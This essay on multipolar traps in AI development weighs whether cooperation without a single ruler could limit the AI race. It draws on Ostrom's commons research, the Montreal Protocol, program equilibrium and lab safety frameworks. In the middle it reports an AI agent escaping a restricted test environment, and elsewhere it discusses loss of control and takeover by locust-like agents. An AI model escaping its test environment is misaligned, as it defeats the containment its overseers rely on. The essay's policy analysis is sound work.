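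In *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but has mixed views on letting it do particular jobs, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He would accept limits on AI that builds the next AI too autonomously, and on uses that threaten jobs too quickly. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans.

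Mowshowitz found Amodei's reply consistent with his other public statements. But Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and points to more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

The two companies' stated positions are close. At a conference in November, as Castro notes, Altman also called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea". On 30 November he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, writing that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future. The statement proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that they had enough safeguards. But *OpenAI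 wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the statement doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't.

Only Alexander, among those in this dispute, openly proposed anything like a Gardener, and he attached a condition that nobody can yet meet. But the distinction between an AI that governs and one that does a job may be hard to maintain. If a minister always accepts an AI system's advice because rejecting it leads to worse results, the minister no longer makes the decisions, even while still signing the orders. As Kulveit and colleagues warned, competition encourages this deference because human judgment is slower.

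Mowshowitz argues that, apart from not building superintelligence, every alternative to handover he knows of is either worse or too unstable to last. He wants somebody to come up with a better plan. Constantin reports that, according to Altman and Brockman, an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment and OpenAI responded in September by suspending training and tests of its strongest models. They wrote that this came "at a real competitive cost", and they want such limits to bind every leading developer so that cautious ones don't fall behind.

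## Cooperation without a single ruler

Limiting every leading AI developer would require an agreement among several companies and at least two rival governments, because nobody has authority over all of them. If such agreements can work and last, Alexander is wrong that only a Gardener can end multipolar traps.

"Meditations on Moloch" itself supports part of the case for cooperation without a single ruler. Friendships, guilds, religions and criminal gangs can all provide the agreements and enforcement that coordination needs, and none of them has to rule the world. But Scott Alexander, who wrote the essay, gives two reasons to doubt that coordination will last.

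One doubt about cooperation without a single ruler is that a superintelligence would have more force than everybody else combined. This is true only if a single system gets that far ahead. Among ten equal powers, any six can enforce a rule against the other four. The doubt therefore depends on the same runaway lead that Alexander's Gardener requires, and it is much weaker if the race stays close.

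The other is that people keep inventing things that nobody can stop. Alexander's examples were digital currencies and the businesses built on them. He expected that after a disaster, such as one involving bioweapons, people would regret having created "untraceable and unstoppable ways of selling products". He was too pessimistic about Bitcoin, since police have traced and seized a lot of it. A better example today is an AI model that anyone can download, because its developer can never recall the copies.

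### Fishers who made their own rules

The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied how people share fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Many earlier scholars had accepted the ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 argument that herders who share a pasture will ruin it. Some concluded that only the state could save such resources, and others that only private ownership could. In *Reflections on the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990), she objected that both groups treat the users like the prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma, who can't change the rules because they are in jail.

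Elinor Ostrom gives the example of two herders who share a meadow. If both limit their herds, each earns 10, and if both overgraze, each earns nothing. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. A government could fine overgrazing by 2, so that a herder who overgrazes alone would earn 9 instead of 11. Suppose, though, that the inspectors live far away and judge correctly only 70% of the time. A herder who overgrazes alone then expects 11 − 1.4 = 9.6, while one who sticks to the limit, and is sometimes fined by mistake, expects 10 − 0.6 = 9.4. The fine deters overgrazing only if the inspectors are right more than 75% of the time. The herders see each other's animals every day, so they might do better by writing their own contract and paying somebody to enforce it.

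In the early 1970s, about a hundred fishers at Alanya, on the Turkish coast, were fighting, sometimes violently, over the best places to fish. Members of the local cooperative spent more than ten years experimenting with rules. Under the system they settled on, every licensed fisher goes on a list each September, and they draw lots for named sites. The sites are spaced so that one net doesn't block the fish from the next. Each day until January, every boat moves one site to the east, and after January they move west. Because the fish migrate along the same coast, this rotation gives everyone an equal chance at them.

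The rules need hardly any policing. Anyone who uses a good site out of turn will probably meet the fisher whose turn it is, since that fisher is eager to use it and likely to arrive on time. The fishers have settled the few violations at the local coffeehouse.

In *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, 2009), Ostrom recalls spending weeks looking for specific rules that successful communities had in common and feeling like "a dope" for not finding any. The rules differed from one community to the next, but the communities shared some more general features, which she called design principles.

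| Principle | What it means |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | People know who may use the resource and where it ends |
| Proportion | Those who benefit more contribute more, under rules that suit local conditions |
| Shared rule-making | Most users can take part in changing the rules |
| Monitoring | The monitors are users or answer to them |
| Graduated penalties | A first offense brings only a small penalty |
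| Quick settlement of disputes | Users have somewhere cheap and nearby to argue it out |
| Freedom to organize | Outside governments let the users make rules |
| Nested layers | In large systems, small groups belong to bigger ones |

Elinor Ostrom had studied policing for fifteen years, and the small penalties puzzled her because economists of crime recommended penalties large enough to make an offense unprofitable. She came to see a small penalty as a way to let offenders know that somebody had noticed and to assure everyone else that they were not the only ones obeying.

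### How often it works

Many communities fail to cooperate. *Analyzing Institutional Failures and Fragilities* (Ostrom, 2015), a chapter in a reissue of the same book, covers two fisheries near Alanya, at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, where the fishers never agreed on effective rules and too many boats fished. Fishers in Sri Lanka rotated their sites much as those at Alanya did but couldn't keep newcomers out, so their profits steadily fell.

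Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, reviewed 91 studies and 77 cases. For every principle, at least twice as many cases supported it as contradicted it. The evidence was weakest for nested layers of governance, the principle that matters most for global cooperation. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the same cases, using a stricter test of success and splitting the principles into eleven. Successful communities followed 8.7 of the eleven on average, while failed ones followed 4.3. Every community that followed ten or more succeeded. Single principles predicted little, and success depended on having enough of them together.

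These are correlations, and a community whose members already trust each other may find it easier both to hold meetings and to save its forest. Experiments avoid this problem for one of the principles, monitoring. EGAP's *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts*, a summary from a network of researchers who run field experiments, reports that monitoring by communities in six countries significantly reduced their use of shared resources. But people have to be willing to monitor. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* found that few of the 80 communities invited to monitor their wells did so, and that communities that found it hard to coordinate were less likely to take part.

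This is good evidence against Alexander's gloomier examples, since it suggests that the fish farmers didn't necessarily need a King of the Lake. It is weaker evidence about the whole world, partly because Alanya's fishers had a government and police above them, and countries do not. National law gave the cooperative its authority, and the fishers left a signed copy of their list with the mayor and the police each year.

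Ostrom (1990) also suggested why some groups stay trapped. Their members may be unable to talk to each other, may not trust each other, or may not expect to share a future. Powerful people may benefit from the present arrangement, or change may come too fast for anyone to adjust. Alanya's rules took over a decade to work out, whereas AI developers now release new models every few months.

For larger problems, Ostrom and her colleagues favored "polycentric" governance, in which many independent authorities make decisions at different levels. Baldwin, McGinnis and Kellner reviewed the evidence on such systems in *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (2024). They found both good and bad results, and call polycentric governance "not a panacea". They also found hardly any research on how these systems change over time, which one would want to know before relying on them to prevent multipolar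 traps.

### The treaty that saved the ozone layer

Countries have escaped at least one global trap without a world government. In the 1970s chemists realized that CFCs, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Any country that gave them up would bear the expense alone and share the benefit with everyone. In 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. They have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by around 2040.

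Several things made it easier to phase out CFCs. A handful of companies made most of the world's supply, with DuPont alone making about a quarter, and they could develop and sell substitutes. Members of the treaty agreed not to trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, so staying out meant losing customers and suppliers. Richer members also paid poorer ones to switch. Air measurements can reveal cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again.

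Harder problems lack some of these advantages.

| | CFCs | Carbon dioxide | The most advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes | No, nearly everyone | Yes, for now |
| Good substitutes | Yes | For many uses | Only less capable AI |
| Trade penalties | In the treaty | Rare | Possible, through chips |
| Outsiders can detect cheating | Yes, from air samples | Mostly | Only in part |

AI does better on this list than one might expect. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a large data center is hard to hide. But inspectors can't tell from outside whether its computers are designing drugs or training the next model. The lack of a substitute is a bigger problem. DuPont could give up CFCs and still sell refrigerants, but a country that gives up the most capable AI also gives up the capability it wanted.

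The ozone treaty may also have been a fairly easy test of cooperation. American officials estimated that the United States would gain far more than it spent even if it acted alone, so the largest producer was hardly in a trap.

### What advanced AI could add

Better technology might make agreements possible that are hopeless now, for instance by letting the parties prove what they will do. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how this could solve even a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Suppose the two village grocers each hand the decision about Sunday opening to a program, and each program can read the other. Grocer A submits a program that keeps the shop closed if the other program is identical, and opens it otherwise. If B submits the same program, both shops stay closed and both grocers get 10. If B submits anything else, A opens, and B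 gets 8 at best. Neither grocer can gain by switching programs, and they don't need fines to enforce the agreement.

AI systems are programs, so in principle they could make promises of this kind. But nobody can yet inspect a large model well enough to know what it will do, and a developer could show inspectors one model and run another. A system that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat, and two systems that have each committed never to back down are worse off than two that can change their minds.

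Cheap monitoring looks more useful in the near term. The filters on the lake save each farm $700 a month, so a pact to use them is worth having if monitoring each filter costs $10 a month, but not if it costs $800. Countries often refuse arms inspections because inspectors would learn their secrets. An AI inspector could read everything in a laboratory, report only whether it found a violation, and then be deleted. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, so they would have to build it together or check each other's work on it.

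AI delegates could also bargain on people's behalf. A thousand fish farmers can't easily meet to work out who should pay whom, but their delegates could get through millions of offers in an afternoon. They would still have to deal with any farmer who refuses to sign without a bribe, whose own delegate would also be a skilled negotiator.

All this helps only when everyone loses by competing. If one side is a locust-like rival, perfectly honest parties would only learn that they had nothing to agree on. Carlsmith compares cooperating with such a rival to cooperating with a leopard.

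The others could still agree to ban the creation of such agents. Nearly everybody would sign, and a coalition with most of the force could enforce the ban if it noticed a violation in time. Suppose a locust starts with 1% of all resources and everyone else has 99%. If it grows by 10% a year and they grow by 8%, they have about 250 years before it catches up. If it doubles every week and they double every two weeks, they have about 13 weeks. A treaty organization that needs a year to call a meeting could respond in time only in the first case.

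### Whether the AI race is a trap

Some developers have written the logic of a race into their own safety rules. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, the company might lower its own requirements if a rival built a dangerous system without proper safeguards. It reasoned that it would then be adding only a little to the total risk, which Steve could also have said about turning off his filter. If it lowered its requirements, it would also press the American government to act. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

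OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar clause. It lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, provided the company says so publicly, judges that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. This should prevent a step-by-step race to the bottom between two companies that both follow the rule, but the least careful developer could still lead all the others to lower their safeguards nearly to its level.

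Governments could set shared minimum standards, and the two that matter most were at least talking in autumn 2026. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported that in September the United States announced regular talks with China about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned this.

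The two governments have a place to talk, which Ostrom would see as having some value. They have announced no limits on what anyone may build, no inspections and no penalties. In Alexander's terms, they have the beginnings of an agreement but no enforcement.

This looks like a multipolar trap. Developers compete for customers, talent and a possibly decisive lead. They can get ahead by spending less time on safety, and nothing binds them all to spend more. Several say they would go slower if the others did. OpenAI's leaders complained of the competitive disadvantage when they suspended training in September.

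But OpenAI did suspend it, and several companies hold back models they could sell, so competition has not yet forced anyone to give up everything. Customers also pay for safety to some extent. Some of the people involved may not feel trapped. If a company or a government wants to win and expects to, its complaint that rivals leave it no choice deserves the same suspicion as the garment manufacturer's regret about low wages.

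A developer who loses control of a superintelligence is likely to be among the victims, whereas Steve's pollution of the lake was never going to kill him. This difference can change the kind of problem developers face. Suppose two developers each value a careful, shared success at 6. Winning a race alone is worth 10, losing it is worth 2, and racing neck and neck is worth 5. But if either developer races, there is some chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing.

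| Chance of disaster | If the rival is careful: care / race | If the rival races: care / race |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 / 8 | 1.6 / 4 |
| 50% | 6 / 5 | 1 / 2.5 |

If the chance of disaster is 20%, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma, so a treaty needs penalties. If the chance is 50%, each side prefers to be careful as long as the other is. The problem is then more like moving the market from Tuesday to Thursday, and reliable inspections might be enough. With these invented figures, the shift between the two situations comes at 40%. But both sides have to believe the danger is that high. If one side puts the chance at 50% and the other at 20%, the second will race, and the first, knowing this, will race too.

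That makes research into how dangerous the systems really are more valuable than it looks, provided that rivals share and believe the results. It also means nobody can be certain whether the AI race is a trap, an arms race that some expect to win, or a misunderstanding, because the answer depends partly on what the competitors believe, and they have reasons to misreport that.

### When a treaty becomes a singleton

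Someone who accepts all this might still say that a treaty strong enough to stop the race would be a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making power at the top. On that view, Alexander would be right except about the details.

The Montreal Protocol shows that a treaty can work without having a ruler's power over its members. They can leave with a year's notice, but hardly any want to. An agreement to end a mutually harmful race could have similarly limited power if its members kept finding it worthwhile and could see that the others were complying.

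An agreement to keep locust-like agents from ever arising would have to apply to people who never signed it, be imposed on them by force if necessary, and stay in effect after its founders had lost interest. Members couldn't be free to leave and build whatever they liked. An organization able to enforce all that would come very close to Bostrom's definition of a singleton.

Even so, it need not be a Gardener, because it would only have to prevent one thing. Its members could inspect each other, vote on changes to the rules and divide its powers so that none of them could use it to take over. They would also lobby, stall and compete for influence inside it, as officials do in every government Alexander criticizes. He would see this as Moloch returning, but it is also how the members would discover their mistakes and remain able to correct them.
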